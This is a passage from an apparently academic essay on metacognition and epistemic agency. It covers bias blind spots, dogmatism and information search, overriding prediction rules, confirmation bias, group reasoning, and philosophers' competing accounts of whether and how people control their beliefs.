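Even someone who looks only at the evidence may look at it selectively. People remember evidence for their views better than evidence against them, accept new supporting evidence more readily, and search where they are likely to find more of it. Kornblith concludes that reflection mostly either changes nothing or makes people more entrenched. Koriat's self-consistency model could explain the entrenchment. A quiz contestant who has five considerations in favour of Sydney and two against might reflect and come up with three more in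 favour. By Koriat's formula, her consistency rises from 0.55 to 0.60, and her confidence should rise with it, although Sydney is still the wrong answer.

But Kornblith's evidence is mainly about what people do without instruction. People reflecting alone became better calibrated when they wrote down a reason against their answer, and more even-handed when they asked how they would have judged a study with the opposite result. Reflection can therefore reduce bias, at least when someone tells people what to look for, but it is unclear how often they would look for it unprompted.

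### Why people do not see their own biases

In 2002 Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross reported surveys in which people rated themselves as less biased than the average American, their classmates and fellow travellers at an airport, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. In a follow-up, people who had rated themselves better than average read about how a bias could have affected their ratings, and still insisted that the ratings were accurate. Pronin argues that the blind spot arises because people judge others by what they do but look inward for signs of their own bias, and find none because bias mostly works unconsciously. Intelligence doesn't seem to help, since Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found in 2012 that people with higher cognitive ability had blind spots at least as large as other people's.

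The philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij argued in 2013 that, for reasons like these, we cannot rely on ourselves to correct systematic biases. Olson (2015), in *A Case for Epistemic Agency*, gives the example of a group in which 60 per cent of the members each think they are more objective than 80 per cent of the group. At most 20 per cent of the group can be right, so at least two thirds of the members who think this are wrong. By Roush's rule, each of them should be no more than one third confident that she is right. But someone with a bias blind spot will assume the figures apply to the others. Ahlstrom-Vij (2013), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, observes that people see why others should take intellectual advice and use reasoning aids, but tend not to see why they should do so themselves.

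Some faults are harder to find in oneself than others. Cassam (2017), in *Diagnostic error, overconfidence and self-knowledge*, calls a fault "stealthy" if it interferes with the reflection that would reveal it. Carelessness isn't very stealthy, since a careless person can be open-minded enough to admit it. But a closed-minded person may well be closed-minded about whether he has that fault, although someone can also be closed-minded about politics without being closed-minded about himself. Cassam puts overconfidence and complacency among the stealthier faults, because people who have them tend to lack the humility to look for them. He allows that people can still discover such faults, for instance through feedback or a shock such as a patient's unexpected death.

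### Dogmatism and the search for information

If closed-mindedness keeps people from recognizing it in themselves, dogmatic people should be worse at noticing their own mistakes. Rollwage, Dolan and Fleming (2018), in *Metacognitive Failure as a Feature of Those Holding Radical Beliefs*, tested this with two samples of 381 and 417 Americans. Participants judged which of two flickering patches contained more dots, rated their confidence, and earned more if their confidence matched their accuracy. They then filled in questionnaires about politics that measured, among other things, their rigidity and intolerance of opposing views. The dot task suits this test because people have no political stake in the answers.

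In both samples, more dogmatic people had slightly lower metacognitive sensitivity, though they were no worse at judging the dots and no more confident overall. In another version of the task, people saw a new set of dots after choosing and before rating their confidence. After a wrong choice, the new dots lowered dogmatic people's confidence less than other people's. After a correct choice, dogmatic people gained about as much confidence as others did. People on the far left and far right were more dogmatic than those in between.

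The links are weak. Sensitivity accounted for between 1 and 1.5 per cent of the differences in dogmatism. With an ordinary correlation of that size, about 54 per cent of the more dogmatic half of the sample would be below the median in sensitivity, compared with 46 per cent of the less dogmatic half. The study also doesn't show which causes the other. People who are bad at noticing mistakes might become dogmatic, or years of dogmatism might make people stop looking for mistakes.

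Schulz, Rollwage and colleagues (2020), in *Dogmatism manifests in lowered information search under uncertainty*, asked whether dogmatic people also act on their doubts less. They tested 370 Americans and then another 364. After judging the dots and rating their confidence, people could pay 5 or 20 points for a second, clearer look. A correct final answer earned 100 points, so a look costing 5 points was worth buying if it raised the chance of being right by more than five percentage points. People decided roughly in line with the formula

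P(second look) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × cost)))

Here β₀ is a person's general readiness to look again, and β₁ and β₂ are the effects of confidence and cost. Both effects were usually negative, meaning that people looked again less often when they were more confident or when looking cost more.

More dogmatic people looked again less often in general (a lower β₀), and their confidence had less influence on whether they did (a β₁ closer to zero). The difference was largest when they were unsure, which is when looking again is most useful. They responded to cost much as others did. They were also slightly less accurate, and in the combined data their reduced searching statistically accounted for about two thirds of that difference. The effects were again small, with willingness to look again explaining between 1 and 2 per cent of the variation in dogmatism.

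In the 2018 study, dogmatic people's confidence was a less reliable guide to whether they were right, and in the 2020 study it also had less effect on what they did. Either effect would reduce leverage only slightly. The results suggest that the people whose beliefs most need checking check them a little less, but are far from showing that these people can't check them.

Confidence can also influence what people look into without helping them choose well. In a French study, Guigon, Villeval and Dreher (2024), in *Metacognition biases information seeking in assessing ambiguous news*, asked people whether ambiguous news items were true and whether they wanted more information. Confidence didn't predict accuracy, yet it was the main influence on whether people asked for more. In the earlier formula for restudying word pairs, c was large and m was about zero, so people chose which items to look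 into no better than chance. The news was ambiguous by design, so confidence is probably more informative about ordinary news, but readers most need to know when to look further if the news is ambiguous.

Bias may be especially hard to correct on moral issues. In *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, Decety, Cohen and Cao (2025) argue that once people see an issue as moral, they are more likely to be highly confident in their view and less willing to look for information that could correct it.

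### Correcting a bias one knows about

Ahlstrom-Vij argues, as Olson reports it, that someone who accepts that she is biased must still recognise every occasion when she is biased, and no others, and correct her judgement by the right amount each time. A teacher might learn, for example, that she gives half of her students six marks too many because she likes them. If she can't tell which half, taking six marks off everyone moves the error to the other students. If she can, deducting less than twelve marks from that half makes their grades more accurate, and deducting more than twelve makes them less accurate.

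Knowing about a bias in general may not be enough to start correcting it. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* describes experiments on group decisions in which people gave more weight to arguments they had encountered more often. They did so even when the repetition was obvious, and sometimes after being warned about it.

Olson thinks that Ahlstrom-Vij sets the standard too high. An archer who misses three feet to the left, adjusts her aim and then misses two feet to the right has overcorrected but still improved. A pianist who can't keep time in fast pieces, however hard she tries, may still learn to play slow ones beautifully. Similarly, people may be unable to correct some biases but able to become better at forming beliefs in many other ways. Olson's own example is a man who learns to tell whiskies apart by reading tasting notes and attending closely to what he drinks.

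Olson is right that partial corrections count, since reliability comes in degrees. But the archer can see where her arrow lands and the whisky drinker can check the label, while the teacher can't look up the mark a student really deserved. Skills improve with this kind of feedback, and biases often persist for lack of it. Olson's examples therefore refute the general claim that we cannot improve ourselves, but they give little reason to think we can correct the biases Ahlstrom-Vij had in mind.

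### Overriding good rules

In *Esoteric Reliabilism*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2019) argues that trying to be reliable can make people less reliable. His main evidence concerns statistical prediction rules, which use a fixed formula to combine a few pieces of information, for example to make a diagnosis or predict whether a borrower will repay a loan. In nearly 100 comparisons, such rules almost always matched or beat experts' own judgement. Clinicians who follow a rule also tend to make more accurate diagnoses than those who follow it only when they see fit.

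Sometimes it is right to override a rule. The psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that predicts very well whether a man will go to the cinema this week. Anyone who learns that the man has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. But people think they have found such exceptions far more often than they have.

Suppose a rule answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and a clinician overrides it on 20 of them. If she can't tell which answers are wrong, she will on average change 16 right answers to wrong ones and correct 4 wrong ones, leaving 68 right. To break even, half of her overrides must correct mistakes, although only a fifth of the rule's answers are mistakes. This takes good metacognitive sensitivity, and overconfidence leads people to think they have it. Winston Sieck and Hal Arkes found in 2005 that overconfidence was why people departed from such rules.

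Much simpler tasks produce the same pattern. If a light flashes in a random sequence, green on 75 per cent of trials and red on the rest, rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75 per cent of the time. People usually predict green on about 75 per cent of trials, trying to guess when the red will come, and are right on only about 62.5 per cent (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

Ahlstrom-Vij argues that people predictably fail to stick to the rule even after learning that it does better, because they can accept that it is reliable and still feel that they can improve on it in the case before them. Cassam gives the example of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who as a young man helped to assess candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He and his colleagues learned from repeated feedback that their predictions were hardly better than guesses, but they went on feeling and acting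 as if each new prediction was sound. Kahneman compared this to an optical illusion in which two equal lines still look unequal after one has measured them.

The comparison allows for some control. Someone who has measured the lines can say they are equal even though they look unequal, and the assessors could likewise have reported low confidence or stopped making predictions, as Roush's rule requires. The case shows that knowing one's record doesn't remove the feeling of certainty, so a person has to act against it every time.

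Ahlstrom-Vij therefore recommends that most people follow certain good rules without considering exceptions, as a strict Kantian doesn't consider lying even when it would do some good. Only an enlightened few would think of the rules as means to true belief. The idea comes from Henry Sidgwick, who thought, for similar reasons, that it might be best to keep utilitarianism from the public. Someone who never considers exceptions avoids making bad ones, but she also can't respond to a real broken leg or notice that a rule has gone out of date. Someone also has to choose the rules, and the enlightened few are presumably prone to overconfidence too, though they could at least compare the rules' track records.

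### When confirmation bias is useful

A person who gives less weight to evidence against her view isn't always worse off, because if her view is right, most of that evidence is misleading. Rollwage and Fleming (2021) used a simulation in *Confirmation bias is adaptive when coupled with efficient metacognition* to find out when discounting such evidence helps.

Each simulated person receives a noisy piece of evidence, chooses between two answers, receives a second piece and then makes a final choice. An unbiased person multiplies her initial odds by the odds that the new evidence supports. A person with a confirmation bias of strength b gives supporting evidence a weight of 1 + b and contrary evidence a weight of 1 − b, so that

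final odds = initial odds × (odds from new evidence)^weight

A third kind of person scales the bias with her confidence, replacing b with b × 2(confidence − 0.5). She has no bias when she is guessing and the full bias when she is certain.

Suppose the new evidence favours the other answer by 3 to 1, and b is 1. The final confidence in the original answer is then:

| Initial confidence | Unbiased | Full confirmation bias | Bias that varies with confidence |
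|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33% | 60% | 38% |
| 95% | 86% | 95% | 94% |

The person with the full bias never changes her mind, but the person whose bias varies with her confidence changes hers when she was unsure to begin with, much as the unbiased person does.

In the simulations, a strong fixed bias reduced accuracy from about 85 to 77 per cent. It did the most harm when the first piece of evidence was weak and the second was strong. The effect of a bias that varied with confidence depended on metacognitive efficiency, the ratio meta-d′/d′. People with this bias did worse than unbiased people when the ratio was below 1 and better when it was above 1. When the ratio was 1 and the evidence was of moderate strength, biased and unbiased people did about equally well.

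Bias helps in that last result because it brings in extra evidence, not because it is good in itself. In the model, a ratio above 1 comes from an extra sample of evidence that informs a person's confidence but not her first choice. The unbiased person uses only the other two samples, while the biased person's final choice also reflects some of the extra sample, through her confidence. Someone who combined all three samples without bias would do at least as well, since no rule beats the correct use of all the evidence.

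The simulation is more useful for explaining when bias does harm. Ratios below 1 are typical, so most people would probably lose accuracy by letting their confidence determine how much contrary evidence to ignore. The loss would shrink as their monitoring improved, and Rollwage and Fleming suggest that better metacognition could reduce political polarisation. That would require training people's metacognitive sensitivity, which has proved much harder to improve than their calibration.

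### Reflecting with other people

Ambardekar's main reply to Kornblith is that people also reflect together. Even if Kornblith is right that people thinking alone seldom find fault with their own beliefs, others will readily do it for them. In an experiment by Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues, people evaluated arguments they had given earlier, some of which the experimenters presented as someone else's. More than half of those who did not recognize their own argument rejected it, and they were more likely to reject it if it was bad. They were evidently able to find the flaw when they first gave the argument, but had not done so.

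Groups also do much better than individuals on some reasoning problems. In one, 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, and people have to work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. The answer is 5 minutes, but most people say 100. According to the journalist David McRaney, 83 per cent of people working alone get at least one of three such questions wrong, while nobody does in groups of three or more. Groups are unlikely to be perfect everywhere, but they also do much better than individuals on the Wason selection task, a well-known logic puzzle.

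Often a group succeeds because one member has already worked out the answer alone, and discussion spreads it to the others. But Patrick Laughlin and colleagues found that groups solving codes did better than even the best individuals. Discussion can also help when everyone is partly wrong, if they are wrong in different ways. This is the advantage of independent errors again, and it is why Ambardekar recommends groups whose members think differently.

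It also explains why discussion can fail. Like-minded people share many of their errors, and their views tend to become more extreme when they talk. The eyewitnesses were also influenced by someone else, becoming surer after an officer praised their choice. Very deep disagreement may not help, because people stop regarding each other as reasonable. Ambardekar mentions the "backfire effect", in which contrary evidence makes people hold a political view more strongly, but this is less of a worry than it once seemed. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested more than 10,000 people on dozens of issues and reported finding almost no sign of it in 2019.

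Ambardekar claims only that social reflection does better than individual reflection under good conditions, and the evidence supports that. A person can use social reflection to correct her own biases if she can bring those conditions about, for example by showing her argument to someone who is likely to disagree. To do so, she needs some doubt about the argument, or a habit of asking others even when she has none.

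### Binding oneself and accepting outside checks

A person can also prevent a bias in advance. The manager could ask a colleague to remove the names from all applications before she reads them. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that fictitious résumés received about 50 per cent more calls from American employers when they carried typically white names than when they carried typically black ones. If the manager never sees the names, they can't bias her, so she doesn't have to work out which applicants she would have favoured, or by how much, in order to correct her judgement.

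Cassam calls such arrangements forcing functions, a term from engineering. Some cars, for example, can't be locked while the key is in the ignition, so drivers don't have to remember to take it out. Researchers constrain themselves in a similar way when they register their predictions and methods before collecting data, as the two sides did in the joint study of overconfidence.

To bind herself to a rule that guards against bias, a person has to accept that she might be biased, and the bias blind spot makes this harder. But she has to accept it only once and in general terms. She can probably agree more easily that names influence people who read applications, including her, than admit that she was unfair to a particular applicant last week.

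Ahlstrom-Vij defends epistemic paternalism for people who won't constrain themselves. This means interfering with their inquiry without their consent so that they form more accurate beliefs. He had already argued in his dissertation, *On Epistemic Agency* (Ahlstrom, 2010), that our tendencies to bias and overconfidence give us reason to require the use of proven methods, such as prediction models in medicine.

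*Science communication, paternalism and spillovers* objects that anyone who interferes must be in an unusually strong position to know what will help, and that most would-be paternalists aren't. This is a serious problem for an official who wants to decide which arguments the public should hear, but less serious for checks that don't depend on anyone's opinion about the case at hand. A hospital can require doctors to use a prediction rule because of its record, without knowing what is wrong with the next patient. An officer who doesn't know which person in a line-up is the suspect can't steer the witness toward the suspect, even by accident.

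## What epistemic agency requires

Epistemic agency is the agency a person is said to exercise in forming, keeping and revising beliefs. Philosophers disagree about what it requires, and some doubt that anyone has it. A manager who asks a colleague to remove the names from job applications is acting, and her opinions of the applicants will probably be fairer as a result. It is less clear that she is acting when she then reads an application and comes to believe that its author is the best candidate.

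### Believing at will

In *Attitudinal Control*, McHugh uses the example of a woman who is offered a fortune to believe that the sky is green. She can say that it is, but however much she wants the money, she can't make herself believe it. Nor could she make herself believe a claim she has no evidence against, such as that it rained on Aristotle's thirtieth birthday. People also can't put off believing something for five minutes, or believe it only on Tuesdays, though they can schedule most of their actions this way.

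Bernard Williams argued that the nature of belief prevents us from believing at will, whereas our inability to blush at will is only a fact about human psychology. Beliefs aim at truth, so if I could acquire one at will, I could acquire it whether it was true or not. But if I knew I had done that, I couldn't regard the result as a belief about how things are. Jonathan Bennett replied by imagining a community, Credam, whose members occasionally will themselves to believe something because it would be good to believe it, and then forget having done so. They know they sometimes do this, but no one remembers willing any belief she now holds.

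*Controlling Attitudes* (Hieronymi, 2004) accepts that the Credamites refute Williams's argument but defends his conclusion on other grounds. On Hieronymi's view, a reason is a consideration that bears on a question. A butler's wish for revenge bears on whether he committed the murder, and anyone who finds such evidence convincing already believes that he did. A reward for believing him guilty bears on a different question, whether that belief would be good to have. Someone who finds the reward convincing will believe that the belief would be useful and may intend to acquire it. To do so, she must then do something to herself, such as visit a hypnotist. The Credamites also do something to themselves, only very quickly. So nobody could believe something for a reward the way she can raise her hand for one.

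*Believing intentionally* (Steup, 2017) defends believing at will with cases in which people have reasons on both sides, deliberate about which attitude to take, and take it because they have decided to. Carl Ginet gives the example of a juror who hears strong arguments from the prosecution and the defence, and decides to believe a witness whose testimony would clear the defendant. This is more plausible than deciding to believe that the sky is green, because the evidence doesn't settle what the juror should believe. But her decision is hard to distinguish from an ordinary conclusion that the witness is probably telling the truth, and Hieronymi can accept that people reach such conclusions.

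McHugh sets out the argument from these facts to the absence of epistemic agency as a puzzle. Each of four claims seems plausible, but they can't all be true:

1. There are things we ought and ought not to believe, just as there are things we ought and ought not to do.
2. If so, we can be responsible for our beliefs, as we can for our actions.
3. Responsibility for beliefs requires the same kind of control over them that we have over our actions.
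4. We don't have that kind of control over our beliefs.

A sceptic accepts the last two claims and concludes that beliefs just happen to us, so we aren't responsible for them. Steup rejects the fourth claim, and McHugh rejects the third. McHugh's best argument is that intentions, like beliefs, can't be formed just to earn a reward. In Gregory Kavka's puzzle, someone offers you a reward for intending to drink an unpleasant toxin, whether or not you then drink it. If you have no reason to drink the toxin, you can't form the intention, however large the reward. Yet we blame people for intending to betray a friend, even if they never get the chance. If we weren't responsible for our intentions, it is hard to see how we could be responsible for the actions that carry them out. Being unable to believe something for a reward is therefore poor evidence that we lack agency over belief, though the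 argument doesn't establish what would be good evidence.

### Kornblith's screening wand

Kornblith looks for agency in reflection and deliberation, where people seem to make up their own minds, and concludes that it isn't there either. Olson reconstructs his argument as follows:

1. Either we directly control the beliefs we reach through reflection or deliberation, or these activities give no support to the idea of epistemic agency.
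2. All beliefs, whether or not we reflected first, ultimately arise from the same kind of mechanism.
3. We have no influence as agents over how that mechanism works.
4. So reflection and deliberation give no support to the idea of epistemic agency.

Kornblith compares forming a belief to using the wand that airport security officers carry. An officer decides where to point the wand, but whether it reacts depends on what it passes over. Similarly, a quiz contestant can direct her attention to what she knows about the Australian parliament, but she doesn't decide whether to find "Canberra" convincing once she does. Kornblith calls epistemic agency "nothing more than a bit of mythology". In *Epistemic Agency*, he argues that even Ernest Sosa, who gives the notion a central place in his theory of knowledge, could remove it from the theory without loss.

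Olson replies that there are good and bad screeners. A bad one might hold the wand too far from the passenger or forget the ankles. A good one has learned to use the wand properly and deserves some of the credit when it detects a knife, although only the wand can detect metal. Olson therefore rejects the first premise, which assumes that agency over belief must be direct control.

Olson also argues that a process can be mechanical and still be partly under our control. We can't make our hair grow faster by our own efforts. We can't simply will our hearts to beat 72 times a minute either, but we can raise our heart rate by sprinting, or lower our resting rate by jogging regularly. Olson thinks belief is like heart rate. He imagines a student, Sophie, who hears an older student say "ad hoc" when he means "ad hominem" and picks up the mistake. After arguing with a friend who corrects her, she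 resolves to give less weight to such flimsy evidence. She has changed how she will form beliefs from now on, without choosing any particular belief.

A critic could reply that all this is ordinary agency with an epistemic goal. Sophie makes a resolution, the officer moves her arm and the jogger runs, and we can describe what each does without mentioning any agency in believing. Olson largely accepts this. He says the agency is epistemic because of its aim, such as forming more accurate beliefs. His comparison with heart rate helps the critic, since nobody thinks that joggers exercise a special cardiac kind of agency.

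The concession matters little for leverage, since someone who makes her beliefs more reliable by ordinary means has still made them more reliable. But it leaves something out. *Accounting for doxastic agency* (Keeling, 2023) illustrates this with Tom, who could ask a hypnotist to make him believe that a meeting starts at eleven. He could also take his colleague Beth to the hypnotist to give her the same belief. If we had only this sort of control, Tom would have much the same relation to his own beliefs as to Beth's. Suppose instead that he investigates properly, finds good evidence that the meeting starts at eleven, and still believes that it starts at noon. His actions were faultless, yet we would criticise him, perhaps more than if he had never looked.

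Lockie (2018), in *Free will and epistemology*, thinks that critics pay too much attention to the last step in forming a belief. He describes a newly qualified driver about to pull away from the kerb. Skipping some checks would be easier and would impress a passenger, but the driver makes the effort to look over his shoulder and sees a cyclist. Seeing the cyclist is automatic, but Lockie argues that we are judging the careful thinking that led up to it, which would have been just as creditable if the road had been empty. He also imagines a case with no final act of perception, in which the physicist Werner Heisenberg works on a mathematical problem and forces himself to keep its elements in mind and resist a familiar but mistaken approach.

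The driver example shows that an automatic last step doesn't cancel the agency that came before it. The physicist example adds less than Lockie suggests, because Heisenberg doesn't choose whether to find his solution convincing when it comes to him. Kornblith could say that Heisenberg pointed the wand with great skill and it then reacted.

### Agency in responding to reasons

Other philosophers look for agency in the very step that Kornblith considers mechanical, the response to reasons.

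Hieronymi distinguishes the managerial control we have over a coffee cup, which we move to suit our purposes, from the evaluative control we have over a belief, which we form or change by settling a question. When a woman learns that she will be driving to the airport in the rush hour, she reconsiders how long the journey will take, and in doing so changes her belief without any further step. Because she has settled the question, other people can ask her why she thinks so and criticise her if her answer is poor. Hieronymi calls this being answerable for a belief, in a way that nobody is answerable for a headache.

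People can also manage their beliefs. Hieronymi describes someone who can't sleep because they are worried about whether friends got home safely through a storm. The wish to sleep is a reason to phone the friends, but only what the friends say is a reason to believe they are safe. Much metacognitive control works like this. A contestant's doubt about her answer "Sydney" gives her a reason to search her memory again, and what she finds gives her a reason to believe "Canberra". By Roush's rule, her doubt can also be evidence in itself if she knows her record.

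McHugh bases responsibility for a belief on the capacity to respond to reasons, meaning the ability to recognise reasons for and against the belief and to change it accordingly. Whether a person has this capacity depends on what she would do in a range of other circumstances, so a wishful thinker is responsible for her belief if she would resist the wish in some of them. Someone with a paranoid delusion fails to recognise reasons, because he explains away whatever evidence he meets. Someone who sincerely rejects a prejudice but can't get rid of it recognises the reasons but can't act on them. The process that produces the belief must also be the person's own, so she isn't responsible for a belief produced by a secret brain implant.

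Most beliefs form automatically, and McHugh counts these too if the person could reconsider them by reasoning. A man who sees a white wall believes it is white without thinking about it, but he could change his mind if he learned his eyesight was faulty.

Kearl (2023) argues in *Epistemic Control Without Voluntarism* that conditional beliefs play the same role in thinking that intentions play in action. An intention is a plan for acting, and a belief of the form "q if p" is a plan for thinking, which records what the person takes to be evidence for what. In his example, Tia draws 99 black balls from an urn of 100 and becomes confident that the last ball is black because she believes that it will be if the others were. Ham draws the same balls, but he becomes confident because a hammer hits him on the head at just the right angle. They have the same evidence and the same confidence, but only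 Tia exercises epistemic agency, because a conditional belief guided her to her confidence, while Ham's merely happened to him.

Simion, in *On Exercising Epistemic Agency*, objects to the idea that people exercise agency only when they actually respond to reasons. A driver who sees a child drowning and continues on his way to a party ignores a very strong moral reason. He is exercising his moral agency badly, which is different from not exercising it. She proposes instead that someone exercises epistemic agency in a belief or statement if two conditions hold:

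- Epistemic norms, such as those requiring good evidence, apply to it.
- The person has an unobstructed capacity to respond to the reasons that those norms provide.

A person can keep a capacity while something prevents her from using it, as a concert pianist still has the capacity to play when she is under water. Simion applies this to Jennifer Lackey's work on false confessions. Interrogators who keep a suspect awake for days block her capacity to respond to evidence, so her confession is not an exercise of her epistemic agency. A liar does exercise his epistemic agency, though badly, because nothing blocks his capacity to respond to evidence.

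Kornblith could accept most of this and still refuse to call it agency. He already describes the mechanism of belief as responsive to reasons, and *Against Epistemic Agency* also denies that such responsiveness explains epistemic agency. The disagreement is therefore partly about the word "agency". But the comparison with intention supports using the word more widely. People form intentions by responding to reasons, without first deciding to form them. If that response is too mechanical to count as agency, ordinary action involves little agency either.

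### Four test cases

The accounts agree that a thermometer is not an epistemic agent. Its readings may be more reliable than most people's beliefs, but it makes no decisions, treats nothing as evidence and can't answer for its readings. Crude self-monitoring wouldn't change this. A thermometer that tested its own sensor and showed an error message when the test failed would withhold doubtful readings, somewhat as the students in Haifa withheld doubtful answers, but it would still have no beliefs over which to exercise agency.

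The accounts disagree about three other cases. The first is a three-year-old who believes most of what she sees and hears. The second is George, who in Simion's example discounts what women tell him. When his colleague Dan, a notorious liar, and Anna, an expert, contradict each other, George believes Dan. The third is Rosa, who has an excellent memory and good judgement, and changes her mind when the evidence changes, but never asks herself how likely she is to be wrong and never feels unsure of an answer.

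The table shows what each account implies about whether they exercise epistemic agency, and whether metacognition is necessary or sufficient for it.

| Account | Three-year-old | George | Rosa | Metacognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control (Steup) | Only if she can decide what to believe | Only if he decided to believe Dan | No, if her beliefs simply come to her | Necessary, not sufficient |
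| Answerability (Hieronymi) | Not fully, until she understands requests for reasons | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Responsiveness to reasons (McHugh) | No | Yes, if reasoning could change his mind | Yes, if reasoning could change her mind | Neither |
| Agency over dispositions (Olson) | Very little | He could, but doesn't | She could, but doesn't | Necessary, not sufficient |
| Plans for thinking (Kearl) | Yes, when she infers | Yes, but badly | Yes | Neither |
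| Unobstructed capacity (Simion) | Yes, to a lesser degree | No, but he is responsible | Yes | Neither |

McHugh says that small children aren't responsible for any of their beliefs, while Simion thinks that agency and responsibility increase as a child becomes better able to respond to reasons. Kearl's standard is the easiest for a child to meet. If she hears barking and concludes that there is a dog outside, a conditional belief has probably guided her. These views conflict less than they seem to, because McHugh is asking when we may hold someone responsible and Kearl is asking what makes a mental event an inference. Keeling allows that infants, and perhaps penguins, have minimal control over their beliefs, but not the kind that would make it fair to criticise them.

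George is the hardest case. Simion objects that, on Lackey's account, George's belief doesn't express his agency, although the failure is clearly his own. But Simion's own account also implies that he isn't exercising his agency, because his prejudice obstructs his capacity to respond to what women say. She holds him responsible because he acquired the prejudice through his own fault. This works if he talked himself into it as an adult. If he absorbed it from his parents at six, he seems no more to blame for the obstruction than the exhausted suspect is for hers. Yet we would still criticise him for believing a known liar over an expert.

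Hieronymi's account works better here. George has settled the question in Dan's favour, so we can ask him why, wherever his prejudice came from. McHugh's verdict depends on how we describe the process that produced the belief. If the process is trusting what people say, it responds to reasons, since George would presumably listen to another man who contradicted Dan. If it is weighing men's word against women's, it may not respond to reasons at all.

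Olson discusses a similar case, a father who thinks, because his daughter's grades are poor, that her university is conspiring against her. He has seen how much help the university offers its students, and Olson says the father "could and should believe otherwise" because he could learn to weigh the evidence more impartially. The same is presumably true of George. But Olson also defines epistemic agency as the motivation and ability to improve how one forms beliefs. George may have no such motivation, in which case the definition, taken strictly, would excuse him and others who care least about the truth.

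### Why most accounts do not require metacognition

On Steup's account, a person deliberates about which attitude to take and then takes it, so she is already monitoring and controlling her own thinking. Olson's account requires metacognition because nobody can set out to form beliefs better without some idea of how well she forms them now. He allows that people also get better at forming beliefs without trying, as a carpenter gets better at hammering nails by doing her job. Rosa may have acquired her good judgement in this way. Metacognition is not sufficient for epistemic agency on either account. A contestant who doubts the answer "Sydney" and passes has monitored her memory and acted on the result, but she may not have decided to believe anything or changed any habit.

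Rosa is an agent under the other four accounts even though she never monitors herself, provided, on McHugh's account, that she could reconsider. Kearl argues that philosophers who make conscious reasoning or reflection essential to epistemic agency mistake an ideal for a requirement. Reflection lets people notice connections they would otherwise miss, but skilled thinkers often manage without it. He says that gifted young mathematicians at the International Mathematical Olympiad automatically make inferences that might take him hours of conscious effort.

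Metacognition isn't sufficient on these accounts either. The toddlers who ask for help when they can't remember where a toy is seem to monitor their memory, in the wider sense of the word, but McHugh would not hold them responsible for their beliefs. An adult who knows that his prejudice is unfounded and can't get rid of it monitors himself quite well, but on McHugh's account he isn't responsible for it in the ordinary way. On Kearl's account, a pang of doubt that lowered someone's confidence without involving any conditional belief would be like Ham's blow on the head. A suspect might realise that her interrogators have worn her down and still not recover the capacity that Simion's account requires.

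Keeling comes closer to making metacognition necessary. She imagines a woman who visits a hypnotist to give up smoking. The hypnotist confuses her with another patient, and she leaves believing that open water is safe. Her visit caused the belief, but only by accident. Keeling argues that beliefs we reach by reasoning aren't accidental in this way because we are aware that we are reasoning about what to believe. She thinks this awareness is part of what makes us agents. But it requires less than what psychologists call monitoring. A person can know that she is working out a sum without any sense of how well it is going, so Rosa might meet Keeling's condition too.

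It matters, though, whether Rosa is unable to monitor herself or just never does. Suppose an optician tells her that her eyesight has become unreliable. This gives her reason to doubt much of what she thinks she sees, and she can respond to it only by considering how well one of her own faculties works. Syndicate's *Believing Against the Evidence* describes a view on which we are responsible for the mechanisms behind our beliefs partly because we can do this, and on which we rightly blame people who keep trusting eyesight they admit is bad. If Rosa can take the optician's warning into account, she has a capacity for metacognition that she has never needed. If she can't, she is unable to respond to an important kind of reason, and on McHugh's and Simion's accounts this limits her agency, however reliable her beliefs have been so far.

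## Whether metacognitive control realises epistemic agency or only accompanies it

On most accounts, Rosa is an epistemic agent although she never assesses her own thinking. Most people do assess theirs, and their agency over their beliefs may still consist partly in acting on those assessments. Similarly, when members of a meeting vote by raising a hand, their voting consists in raising a hand, even though people elsewhere vote on paper. Philosophers say that raising a hand realises voting. If a member coughs nervously as she votes, the cough only accompanies her vote. The nerve signals that lift her arm help to produce the vote, but they are not something she does.

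When a quiz contestant doubts "Sydney" and searches her memory again, her doubt could play any of these parts:

- On the by-product view, the doubt is like the cough. It accompanies her thinking and changes nothing.
- On the inner-cause view, the doubt is like the nerve signals. It makes her search again, but as a process inside her and not as something she does.
- On the constitutive view, searching again because of the doubt is like raising a hand. It is what her epistemic agency consists in at that moment.

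Experiments can test the by-product view, and those in which feedback or a reworded question changed both confidence and behaviour count against it. They can't show which of the other two views is right, since doubt has effects on either view. For that we need cases in which agency and acting on confidence seem to occur separately. The constitutive view faces a serious objection if someone can act on her confidence without exercising any agency, and the inner-cause view faces one if we can't describe what the contestant does, as an agent, without mentioning her assessment of herself.

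### Sosa on judging and guessing

Ernest Sosa holds the best-known constitutive view. Freitas and Santos (2021), in *A brief discussion of the empirical plausibility of the reflective epistemic agency*, explain that he treats belief as a performance, like an athlete's or a musician's. A belief is accurate if it is true, adroit if it comes from competence, and apt if it is true because of that competence. Sosa calls apt belief animal knowledge, and he accepts that most of what we know is of this kind. Reflective knowledge also requires a view of how reliable the sources of one's beliefs are, and he thinks only this kind of knowledge involves full agency. He thinks an agent controls her judgements directly, though she can affect some other mental states only indirectly and others not at all.

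Sosa uses an eye test in *Judgment and Agency* (2015) to explain why judgement needs a second level. A man reads out the letters on a chart until they are so small that he feels he is guessing. Without knowing it, he is still almost always right. His answers are apt, since his good eyesight explains why they are correct, but Sosa denies that they are judgements. Someone who judges aims to answer aptly, not just correctly. She can't pursue that aim without some idea of whether she is competent to read letters of this size at this distance. In a full judgement, she competently assesses that she is, and this assessment guides her to answer. If she assesses that she isn't, the assessment guides her to suspend judgement.

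Kornblith's regress seems to threaten this view, because the assessment of her eyesight might need an assessment of its own. Sosa replies that the second-level assessment need only be animal knowledge, which means it has to be reliable but she doesn't have to check it.

The eye test also helps Sosa answer Kornblith's charge that Sosa's theory doesn't need agency. The man who thinks he is guessing may be as reliable as someone who judges, so reliability can't be the difference between them. Kornblith could reply that they differ only in confidence, since the guesser has little. That reply works only if having low confidence doesn't amount to assessing oneself, which is disputed.

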